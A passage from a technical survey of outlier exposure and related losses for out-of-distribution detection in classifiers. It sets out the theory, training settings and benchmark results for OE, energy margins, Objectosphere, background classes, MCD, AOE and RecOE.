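Maximising the entropy of the outlier predictions, by using $-H(p)$ as the outlier term, looks like an equally good choice. It has the same minimum, a uniform prediction. The gradients with respect to logit $z_k$ are very different, however:

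$$\text{uniform cross-entropy: } p_k - \frac{1}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{negative entropy: } p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

For ten classes, with the remaining probability shared equally among the other nine, the gradients on the top logit are:

| Probability of the top class | Uniform cross-entropy | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

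Maximising entropy directly works well on outliers about which the classifier is already fairly unsure. It is much weaker on confident errors, which are the ones the training is supposed to remove. On an outlier that the classifier labels with 99% confidence, the gradient is 13 times smaller than under OE, and at 99.99% it is almost zero. As with label smoothing and the confidence penalty, the difference arises because uniform cross-entropy has no upper limit and entropy does.

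The network can minimise the outlier term by shrinking its features. Dhamija and colleagues proved that if the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero gives a uniform prediction and so minimises the loss. In their digit experiment, the entropic open-set loss reduced the average length of the feature vector from 32.3 to 1.5 on Devanagari characters and from 94.9 to 50.1 on digits. The digit vectors therefore went from about three times as long as the Devanagari ones to more than thirty times as long. Any feature vector that is orthogonal to the weights of every class also gives equal logits, whatever its length.

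### What an ideal classifier would predict

Some inputs could plausibly come from either the labelled data or the outlier collection. OE gives the classifier two conflicting targets for these inputs, and the best compromise between them can be calculated exactly.

Take an input $x$ that has density $d_{\text{in}}$ in the ID data and $d_{\text{out}}$ among the outliers. Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability that it belongs to class $k$, given that it is ID. Its contribution to the expected loss is

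$$d_{\text{in}} \sum_k \pi_k(-\log p_k) + \lambda\, d_{\text{out}} \sum_k \frac{1}{K}(-\log p_k)$$

Dividing by $d_{\text{in}}$ and writing $r = d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}$ for the density ratio gives

$$\sum_k \left(\pi_k + \frac{\lambda r}{K}\right)(-\log p_k)$$

This is a cross-entropy with weights that sum to $1 + \lambda r$ instead of 1. It is smallest when the prediction is proportional to the weights:

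$$p_k = \frac{\pi_k + \lambda r/K}{1 + \lambda r}$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the ideal predictions are:

| Density ratio r | Top probability, clean label | Top probability, label split evenly between two classes | Probability of each class that the input cannot belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.498 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

OE barely changes the prediction for an input that is a hundred times more common in the ID data than among the outliers, but it makes the prediction nearly uniform if the ratio is reversed.

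The predicted class doesn't change, because the formula adds the same amount to every class and divides all of them by the same number. In principle, then, OE doesn't reduce accuracy. But a real network has limited capacity and uses the same weights for both tasks, so its accuracy can rise or fall.

For cleanly labelled inputs, MSP also falls steadily as $r$ rises, so ranking inputs by MSP amounts to ranking them by the density ratio. The ratio compares the ID data with the outliers chosen for training, not with unfamiliar inputs in general. If an OOD test image resembles the ID data more than it resembles those outliers, the ideal classifier treats it as familiar. Where neither dataset has any inputs, the formula doesn't apply, and the network extrapolates as it did before.

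In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues proved the same result in different notation, treating λ as the prior odds that an input is an outlier. The probability that $x$ is ID is then $w = 1/(1+\lambda r)$, and the optimal prediction is $w\,\pi_k + (1-w)/K$, a mixture of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. They add that the result is asymptotic and that training may approach it extremely slowly.

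An experiment with contaminated outliers shows how far real training can end up from the theoretical optimum. *Improving robustness of classifiers by training against live traffic* (Sricharan, Saketh and Srivastava, 2018) proposes taking the outliers from the unlabelled inputs that reach a deployed classifier. Many of these will be ordinary ID data. In the extreme case all of them are, so $r$ is 1 everywhere. With λ = 1 and ten classes, every class probability π should then become (π + 0.1)/2, which preserves every ranking of inputs and classes.

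In practice, the area under the precision-recall curve for classifying CIFAR images, which depends only on such rankings, fell from 0.877 to 0.792. Weighting each unlabelled input according to the classifier's current MSP brought it back to 0.873. When the traffic was half CIFAR and half SVHN, the weighted version separated the two with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 68% for an ordinary classifier. The test used house numbers of the same kind as those in the traffic, so the 99.9% is little evidence of how well the method detects new kinds of outlier.

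### Class certainty is part of the score

MSP measures the density ratio alone only if every label is clean. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' notation, the ideal MSP is

$$w\left(\max_k \pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}$$

It is high only if the input is probably ID and its class is clear. An image that is certainly ID but equally likely to be a cat or a dog gets 0.5, which is lower than the 0.70 for an image whose class is clear but which is as common among the outliers as in the ID data.

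Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case where this makes detection fail. A classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform across countries. If the outliers are photographs of poker chips, the best prediction for those is uniform too. No score computed from the classifier's probabilities can separate the two, although people can easily tell them apart by eye.

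A model with an explicit output for "outlier" avoids the problem with the coins. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two such designs with OE. One adds a background class for all the outliers. The other trains a discriminator, a two-class network that only classifies inputs as ID or OOD. In theory, both the background class's probability and the discriminator's output depend only on the density ratio. All three methods used the same architecture and training schedule, with OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as the outliers. The table shows the percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, so random guessing would miss 95%.

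| Detector | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 model, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 60.43 | 47.87 | 80.55 | 75.50 |
| OE, MSP | 54.05 | 9.58 | 84.64 | 47.36 |
| Background class, its own probability | 72.00 | 2.36 | 93.94 | 11.58 |
| Background class, top probability of the other classes | 55.16 | 7.51 | 84.50 | 37.06 |
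| Discriminator trained on its own | 83.79 | 6.21 | 96.50 | 14.28 |

The pure density-ratio scores are the best at detecting house numbers and the worst at detecting images that resemble the ID data. The discriminator for CIFAR-100 does slightly worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 images. Class certainty therefore helps the detector when the test images differ from the training outliers, even though it looks like a flaw in the coin example. The classifier may give two species similar probabilities for an image of an unknown animal, even if the image looks nothing like the outliers.

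The protection is clearest when the outliers are badly chosen. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 models with SVHN as the only outliers. A discriminator that shared its lower layers with a classifier detected SVHN almost perfectly but averaged only 55.6% AUROC on the other OOD sets. OE averaged 78.9% on those sets, about one percentage point above the ordinary classifier.

If the score includes class certainty, the choice between OE and a background class matters little. Over five combinations of ID data and outliers, the average share of missed images was 19.5% with OE, 19.6% with a background class and 60.8% with an ordinary classifier. The background-class model was scored by the highest probability among the other classes. Hendrycks and colleagues earlier found a background class less effective than OE, but different scoring may explain this. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend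 the background class with this score for unknown situations, since it also handles the coins.

OE is also weak when labels are scarce, because its ID term needs labelled inputs, whereas a discriminator can learn from unlabelled ones. With labels for only a tenth of CIFAR-10, OE reached 72.5% accuracy and missed 86.4% of OOD images on average. A classifier that shared its layers with a discriminator trained on all the images reached 86.7% accuracy, and the discriminator missed 28.4% of OOD images.

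### The procedure

The settings below are those of Hendrycks and colleagues unless another source is named.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data. For CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet they used a Wide ResNet, a common convolutional network, for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve.
2. Collect the outliers. Remove any that belong to the training classes, and any that also appear in the OOD test sets.
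3. At each training step, draw one batch of labelled inputs and one batch of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who built on the original code, used 128 and 256. Average cross-entropy over the labelled batch and uniform cross-entropy over the outliers, then add the two averages with weight λ on the outliers.
4. Fine-tune the whole network in this way. For images, use λ = 0.5 and 10 epochs, with the learning rate starting again at 0.001. For text, use λ = 1.0 and 2 epochs.
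5. Choose an OOD score, and set its threshold on ID data that played no part in training.

The two averages in step 3 have to be separate. If the code averages over all 384 inputs together, the outliers get twice the intended weight relative to the labelled data, because there are twice as many. With separate averages, a larger outlier batch makes the gradient less noisy without changing the outlier term's weight, λ. For Places365, whose images are much larger, Hendrycks and colleagues used 512 outliers per step, 5 epochs and a starting learning rate of 0.0001.

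An epoch here is one pass through the labelled data, and the outlier collection can be far larger. With 50,000 labelled images and the batch sizes above, ten epochs use about a million outliers. The original outliers for CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, so fine-tuning used only about 1% of the collection. Limiting the outlier pool to 50,000 images made almost no difference to detection.

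That collection is no longer a sensible choice, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in their code repository. They removed images that belong to the CIFAR classes or to classes in two scene datasets often used as OOD test sets.

Fine-tuning with OE is a compromise to save time. On CIFAR-10, with the detector set to catch 95% of outliers, fine-tuning reduced the share of ID images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, while training with OE from the start reduced it to 6.2%. Training from the start sometimes also needs more GPU memory, but it is the better option for a network that has to be trained anyway.

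### How much λ matters

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ without using any OOD test set. They used random noise and damaged training images as stand-ins for outliers. The damaged images were averages of two pictures, pictures cut into 16 squares and shuffled, and pictures with inverted or shifted colours. They kept λ low enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged.

For cleanly labelled inputs, λ doesn't affect the ideal ranking because it only multiplies $r$, but it can change the ranking when some inputs are ambiguous. For example, suppose one ten-class input is clean with $r = 1$, and another is ambiguous with a top class probability of 0.6 and $r = 0.1$. Their ideal MSPs are 0.70 and 0.58 at λ = 0.5, but 0.40 and 0.52 at λ = 2, so their order reverses. Raising λ makes the ranking depend more on the density ratio and less on class certainty.

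Bitterwolf and colleagues trained OE models from scratch with five values of λ and OpenImages as the outliers (percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images):

| λ | CIFAR-10 model, OpenImages | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 model, average over OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.60 | 48.37 | 52.35 |
| 0.25 | 7.74 | 51.77 | 46.40 |
| 0.5 | 4.85 | 53.06 | 36.43 |
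| 1 | 3.46 | 54.05 | 35.03 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 55.99 | 33.25 |

As λ grows, the CIFAR-10 model gets steadily better at detecting new images from OpenImages, the outlier collection it trained on, but steadily worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. The theory predicts this pattern if OpenImages is a poor guide to how CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one training run, but the standard deviation across five runs at λ = 1 was only 0.6 points for CIFAR-100 images, so the trend is probably real.

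The CIFAR-100 model did much worse with a small λ, almost entirely because of easy test sets. At λ = 0.1 it missed 56% of smooth-noise images and 70% of house numbers, compared with 0.1% and 47% at λ = 1. It missed between 82% and 85% of CIFAR-10 images at every λ tested. Accuracy varied by less than half a point for both models.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default, and these figures give no strong reason to avoid either that value or 0.5. If the expected outliers resemble the ID data, however, a much smaller value is worth trying. Tuning on artificial noise, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, won't reveal the harm a large λ does on such inputs.

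### Choosing a score after training

Any of the usual scores works on a network trained with OE, but Hendrycks and colleagues got better results from the outlier term of the loss itself. They compute the uniform cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, for each test input and flag the input if the value is low, since a low value means that the prediction is close to uniform. Averages over all OOD sets were:

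| ID data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, uniform cross-entropy | ID images flagged, MSP | ID images flagged, uniform cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.81 | 97.92 | 9.50 | 9.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.89 | 88.46 | 38.50 | 33.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.18 | 95.45 | 13.99 | 7.45 |
| Places365 | 90.57 | 92.53 | 28.21 | 19.58 |

(All values are percentages. The last two columns give the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.)

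This helps because, in the ideal prediction, a class $k$ that the input cannot belong to ($\pi_k = 0$) gets probability $(\lambda r/K)/(1+\lambda r)$, which depends on the input only through the density ratio $r$. MSP does not use these small probabilities, but most of the terms in uniform cross-entropy come from them.

Suppose a ten-class model gives one input probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 for two classes and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other eight. It gives a second input 0.50 for one class and splits the rest equally among the other nine. MSP is 0.50 for both inputs, but uniform cross-entropy is 5.49 for the first and 2.67 for the second. The first input looks like a familiar object on the border between two classes. The second input's cross-entropy is much closer to 2.30, the value for a uniform prediction.

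Data with many classes has more such borders and more small probabilities to average over, which fits the larger gains on Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The largest gain was on Gaussian noise, where the Tiny ImageNet model's AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. Uniform cross-entropy takes no extra computation, so it's a better default than MSP for a network trained with OE. It can't help with the euro coins, because every class is possible on the common side.

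Borders cause similar trouble in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. In *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020) paste artificial patches into street scenes and apply the OE loss to the pixels inside them. Where two objects meet, two logits dominate and MSP is low, so the detector raises false alarms there. They reduce these false alarms with temperature scaling. A temperature above 1 lowers MSP less on border pixels than on outlier pixels whose remaining logits are all similar.

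### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE on five image datasets and three text datasets. The Tiny ImageNet and Places365 models trained on outliers from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, without the images that belong to ImageNet-1K. The text models trained on sentences from Wikipedia articles. All results are averages over ten runs and use MSP as the score (%):

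| ID data | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE | ID inputs flagged before OE | ID inputs flagged after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
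| SST | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

The share of ID inputs flagged as outliers is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers for images and 90% for text. 20 Newsgroups sorts online discussion posts into 20 topics, TREC sorts questions into 50 types, and SST labels film reviews as positive or negative.

These were large gains for a few epochs of extra training, and they carried over to outliers unlike those used in training. The SVHN model was trained with photographs of ordinary scenes and objects as outliers, but it also detected emojis and photographed letters of the alphabet almost perfectly. Networks with a different architecture improved too, as did classifiers that give each class its own yes-or-no probability. For those classifiers, training the outputs to be low on outliers raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 97.1%.

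The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of OE, because several OOD sets are artificial. Three of the eight sets for CIFAR-100 are noise or computer-generated blobs, and OE made some of its largest gains on these. On the five sets of photographs, the average AUROC rose from 73.1% to 83.5%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 15 across all eight sets.

How to judge some of the text results also depends on what the detector is for. One of the OOD sets for the SST model consisted of IMDB film reviews, and OE raised the AUROC on them from 54.3% to 85.9%. This counts as a success on the benchmark, but a user might well prefer an answer to a warning, because the reviews are positive or negative like those in SST and the classifier has the right classes for them.

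### New classes that resemble the old ones

OE did much less for some of the hardest tests in the same paper (%):

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE | ID images flagged before OE | ID images flagged after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 43.5 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | 63.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 65.3 |
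| Places365 | Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 |

Places69 contains 69 types of scene that are missing from Places365. The Places365 model learned to distinguish scenes from the objects in ImageNet, but it hardly improved at distinguishing new types of scene from known ones. The density ratio probably explains this, because ImageNet-22K consists mainly of pictures of objects, and a photograph of an unknown type of scene looks far more like Places365 than like those outliers. A network can bring the outlier term close to its minimum just by learning to separate scenes from objects, and nothing then pushes it to learn finer distinctions.

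The CIFAR-100 failure is harder to explain in this way. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images themselves from the outliers. The model therefore probably saw plenty of other pictures of airplanes, trucks and the rest of the CIFAR-10 classes as outliers during training, and still failed to recognise those classes as unfamiliar. Overlap between the classes may be part of the cause. For example, the model has to be confident on CIFAR-100's pickup trucks but unsure on CIFAR-10's trucks, and the two can be hard to tell apart at 32×32 pixels.

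The result also held with a different set of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, trained with OpenImages instead, had an average AUROC of 75.5% on CIFAR-10 over five runs, almost exactly the original figure. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, they also accepted 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 80.6% for an ordinary classifier.

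## Alternatives to the uniform target

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to make near-uniform predictions on outliers. Other losses can use the same outliers to train it to give unfamiliar inputs small logits, short feature vectors or a class of their own. Each loss shapes a different quantity, so each needs an OOD score based on that quantity. Most of the comparisons below use the missed share, the percentage of OOD images accepted as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

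### Energy margins

Liu and colleagues train the energy score itself. The energy $E(x)$ should be low on ID inputs and high on outliers, so they add two squared hinge terms to cross-entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\right]\right)$$

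A hinge term is zero once an input lies on the right side of its margin. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $m_{\text{in}} = -23$, $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ and λ = 0.1. With these margins, an ID image with energy −20 adds 3² = 9 to the bracket, as does an outlier at −8, while an ID image at −25 adds nothing.

To set the margins, Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the average energies that the ordinary classifier gives to ID inputs and to outliers. They tried several values and kept the pair with the lowest missed share on validation data. For CIFAR-100 this gave $m_{\text{in}} = -27$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. The value of $m_{\text{out}}$ mattered little, but setting $m_{\text{in}}$ too low made training difficult. $m_{\text{in}}$ should be the lower of the two, but the paper's main text lists the candidate values the wrong way round. They also tried a single margin on the difference between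 the two energies, but the energies then failed to settle.

Since energy depends on the overall level of the logits and the probabilities don't, energy training can separate outliers without flattening their predictions, which OE cannot do. If an input is $r$ times as common among the outliers as in the ID data, the two hinge terms balance at

$$E^* = \frac{m_{\text{in}} + r\, m_{\text{out}}}{1 + r}$$

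With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input that is equally common in the training data and the auxiliary outliers gets an energy of −14. The weight λ does not affect this energy, and the class probabilities stay at their true values.

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved this result and concluded that the ideal energy score depends only on the density ratio $r$. Like a discriminator's output, this score therefore lacks the class certainty that helps OE on images resembling the ID data.

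Liu and colleagues found energy training clearly better than OE, but two later comparisons did not. One is Bitterwolf and colleagues' own, and the other comes from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The average missed shares were (%):

| Comparison | ID data | Training outliers | OE | Energy margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
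| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 58.1 | 47.6 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | 61.9 | 66.9 |

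The original gains come from one training run per model. More than half of the average gain on CIFAR-100 comes from one of the six OOD sets, house-number images, where the share of OOD inputs missed fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. None of the six sets was near-OOD.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the energy model for CIFAR-10 missed 65.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 54.1% for OE and 60.4% for an ordinary classifier. The theory predicts this, although the comparison slightly favours OE because they trained the OE models from scratch and only fine-tuned the energy models.

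Shen and colleagues' results show the same pattern more sharply. With Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers, the energy model detected every image in two sets of resized photographs. But on Places365 scenes its AUROC was 68.3%, compared with 91.8% for OE and 89.9% for the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers. Energy training is a reasonable choice if the expected outliers resemble the training outliers or differ plainly from the ID data, but it is risky otherwise.

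*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) proposes a variant that removes the need to tune the margins, for data in which some classes have far more examples than others. It normalises each class's energy over the training batch, so that the shares for ID inputs and outliers add up to one. The targets for the two shares are then 1 and 0, whatever the dataset.

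### Objectosphere: short features for outliers

A classifier can also signal unfamiliarity through the length of its feature vector $F(x)$, the input to the last layer. Dhamija and colleagues noticed that ordinary networks already tend to give unknown inputs shorter feature vectors than known ones. Their Objectosphere loss exaggerates this tendency. It keeps the uniform target for outliers and adds a penalty on length:

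$$\text{ID inputs: } -\log p_y + \lambda \max(0,\, \xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert)^2 \qquad \text{outliers: } -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k + \lambda \lVert F(x) \rVert^2$$

The constant ξ is the minimum length for familiar inputs.

The uniform target alone also allows long feature vectors at right angles to the weights of every class, but a small change in the direction of such a vector can move the prediction far from uniform. If a vector of length 30 tilts by 10 degrees towards a class whose weight vector has length 1, that class's logit rises by 5.2. For a vector of length 1.5, the same tilt adds only 0.26. If the last layer has no bias terms, a short feature vector limits the gap between any two logits, whatever its direction.

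The matching score is MSP multiplied by the feature length. If an unfamiliar input and a familiar one both have an MSP of 0.9 but have feature lengths of 2 and 50, MSP alone cannot separate them, but their scores are 1.8 and 45.

*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) provides evidence from outside image classification. Raman spectroscopy identifies substances by how they scatter light, and the classifier had to recognise 20 amino acids while rejecting other spectra. With Objectosphere, 0.26% of known samples gave an inconclusive result, 89% fewer than with the uniform target alone.

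Objectosphere suits networks of this size, whose features are easy to read out and whose last layer can work without bias terms. It makes little sense for a network that normalises its features, because normalisation removes the feature length that the score depends on.

### An extra class for everything else

The most literal remedy is to add an output for "none of these", the background class that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared with OE. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on K + 1 logits:

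$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}\right]$$

An extra class is closely related to the energy score. If $E$ is the energy of the K ordinary logits, the probability of the extra class is

$$p_{K+1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E + z_{K+1})}}$$

The probability of the extra class, $p_{K+1}$, rises with the energy plus the extra logit. Dhamija and colleagues describe an older design that holds the extra logit constant, so that ranking inputs by $p_{K+1}$ is the same as ranking them by energy.

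Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend using the highest probability among the other K classes as the score. Ideally, this score equals the probability that the input is ID times the probability of its most likely class. In their coin example with ten countries, the common side of the euro coin scores 0.1 and a poker chip scores 0.

Dhamija and colleagues object that an extra class forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, however little they have in common. They trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as the extra class and then gave it Devanagari characters. Most landed in the region for letters, but many others overlapped with the digits. Some of those were far from the boundary, and the classifier labelled them as digits with high probability.

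Li and colleagues tested the approach with a deliberately narrow choice of outliers. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on two in-distribution classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and measured how well it detected the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. They judged class similarity using embeddings from BERT, a language model. The network detected bottles and cans, which are close to cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the in-distribution classes.

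The network saw only two kinds of outlier, so it could reduce its loss by learning what cups and skyscrapers look like. The test shows how badly the method can fail with poor outliers, but it is weaker evidence about collections of several hundred thousand varied images. Li and colleagues also didn't train an OE model on the same four classes, so the failure may not be specific to the extra class. They still consider an extra class the most natural fix for a classifier that can't answer "none of these", provided the examples in that class represent what the detector will meet. They point out that in driving, the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

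With broader outliers, the extra class performs about as well as OE. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests an extra-class method called OCL on the OpenOOD benchmark. On CIFAR-100, OCL had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.9%, against 88.3% for OE, and a far-OOD AUROC of 83.7%, against 81.4%. On ImageNet-200, it was slightly worse than OE on near-OOD inputs and 1.6 points better on far-OOD ones.

An extra class is the better choice when some familiar inputs have no clear class, as with the coins, or when the unwanted inputs are of a few known kinds, such as a factory camera's frequent photos of an empty conveyor belt.

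### Two heads that disagree

Two classifiers trained from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (MCD, 2019) turns this tendency into a training objective. A single network extracts features, and two separate final layers, called heads, classify them.

Training has two steps, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises. Both heads first learn the labelled ID data. Then an unlabelled collection that mixes ID inputs and outliers joins the training, and the network learns to increase the discrepancy on it:

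$$d(x) = H(p^{(1)}) - H(p^{(2)})$$

Here $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ are the two heads' predictions, and $H$ is entropy. Training on the labelled data still keeps the heads in agreement on familiar inputs, including the unlabelled ones.

The discrepancy is largest when one head gives a uniform prediction and the other puts all its probability on one class. MCD therefore trains one head much as OE would and trains the other to put its probability on one class. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' probabilities. For ten classes, it is 1.8 in the extreme case and near zero when both heads confidently predict the same class.

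MCD can train on an unlabelled collection that still contains ID inputs, so it could be used to learn from the inputs that reach a deployed classifier. This is no advantage if a clean set of outliers is already available. Because the loss relies on entropy, an outlier that both heads label very confidently provides hardly any training signal. The loss also does nothing to make the heads disagree on kinds of outlier that are missing from the unlabelled data.

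### Softened targets: AOE

Wan and colleagues accept OE's general approach but dispute its target. A school bus is not in CIFAR-10, but it looks more like a truck than like a cat, and a uniform target tells the network to ignore the resemblance. They call this over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), instead takes the classifier's own prediction for the outlier, softens it with a temperature T, and uses the result $q_T = \text{softmax}(z/T)$ as the target:

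$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[D(q_T, u) + D(p, q_T)\right]$$

$D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, such as the KL divergence, and $u$ is the uniform distribution. Minimising the first distance pushes the softened target towards uniform, and minimising the second pulls the prediction towards the softened target. Training optimises $T$ along with the network and keeps it between 1 and 10. A variant alternates between updating $T$ and updating the network. The detector doesn't use $T$ at test time.

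The theoretical case starts from the separation Δ, the average MSP on ID inputs minus the average MSP on outliers. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average gaps between the two largest logits on ID inputs and on outliers, let $\nu^2$ be the variance of that gap on outliers, and write $a = (K-1)e^{-\mu_{\text{out}}}$. The theorem states that

$$\Delta \leq \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - \frac{1}{1 + a} - \frac{a}{2(1+a)^2}\,\nu^2 + R$$

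The proof assumes that the score is MSP and that $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is at most $\log(K-1)$. The remainder R contains the higher-order terms and the errors from several approximations, and the proof does not bound its size.

The formula doesn't support Wan and colleagues' interpretation of the variance term as a penalty for shrinking the gaps too far. Under the theorem's assumption, $a$ is at least 1, and both subtracted terms get smaller as $\mu_{\text{out}}$ falls. Leaving R aside, the bound is highest when $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\nu^2$ are both zero, which happens when every outlier gets a uniform prediction. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a lower value wouldn't prove worse separation.

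A second theorem compares a single training step under a uniform target with one under a softened target $q$, assuming that the step acts directly on the logits and that the target stays fixed during the step. With step size η, the gap between the two largest logits shrinks by $\eta(p_a - p_b)$ under the uniform target and by $\eta[(p_a - p_b) - (q_a - q_b)]$ under the softened one, where $a$ and $b$ now stand for the two top classes. For logits of (6, 1, 0) and T = 2, the gap shrinks by 0.98η under the uniform target and by 0.17η under the softened one.

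This theorem is sound, but it only shows that softened targets move the prediction more slowly. If all the logits are equal, the prediction and the softened target are both uniform and the outlier loss is zero, so AOE's loss still has a minimum at the same point as OE's. A bound in the appendix favours a finite temperature, but it assumes that the model's own prediction, plus a little noise, correctly describes which classes an outlier resembles.

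The case for AOE therefore rests on its experiments. Using ResNet-18 networks and MSP, Wan and colleagues obtained these averages (%):

| ID and OOD data | Missed, OE | Missed, AOE | AUROC, OE | AUROC, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 19.8 | 17.4 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 13.1 | 10.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 30.7 | 30.1 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 54.8 | 46.1 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
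| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 52.6 | 50.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 35.2 | 33.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The one large gain, on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, comes mainly from house numbers, where the missed share fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. It also depends on the network, since with a Wide ResNet the far-OOD missed share only fell from 36.3% to 35.0%. The CIFAR-100 model's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was almost the same with OE (76.7%) and AOE (76.8%), although resemblance between classes should matter there. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, an ordinary classifier with no outlier training had an AUROC of 90.1%, higher than with either method.

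An ablation also casts doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues replaced the softened predictions with random soft labels, which carry no information about resemblance. On CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, the random labels raised the AUROC from 81.4% to 84.1%, more than half of AOE's full gain. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, however, they did slightly worse than OE, so the softened predictions seem to provide some benefit that random labels don't.

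AOE takes very little work to try if an OE pipeline already exists, since it changes only the outlier targets. It also improved three other OE variants in the same tests. The starting value of T affects the result and needs some tuning. Wan and colleagues expect little benefit if the outliers resemble none of the classes, because the softened predictions are then close to uniform anyway.

### Feature subspaces: RecOE

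Shen and colleagues separate ID inputs from outliers using their features instead of their logits. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces of feature space, each spanned by a limited set of directions. One is meant to capture how ID features vary, and the other how outlier features vary.

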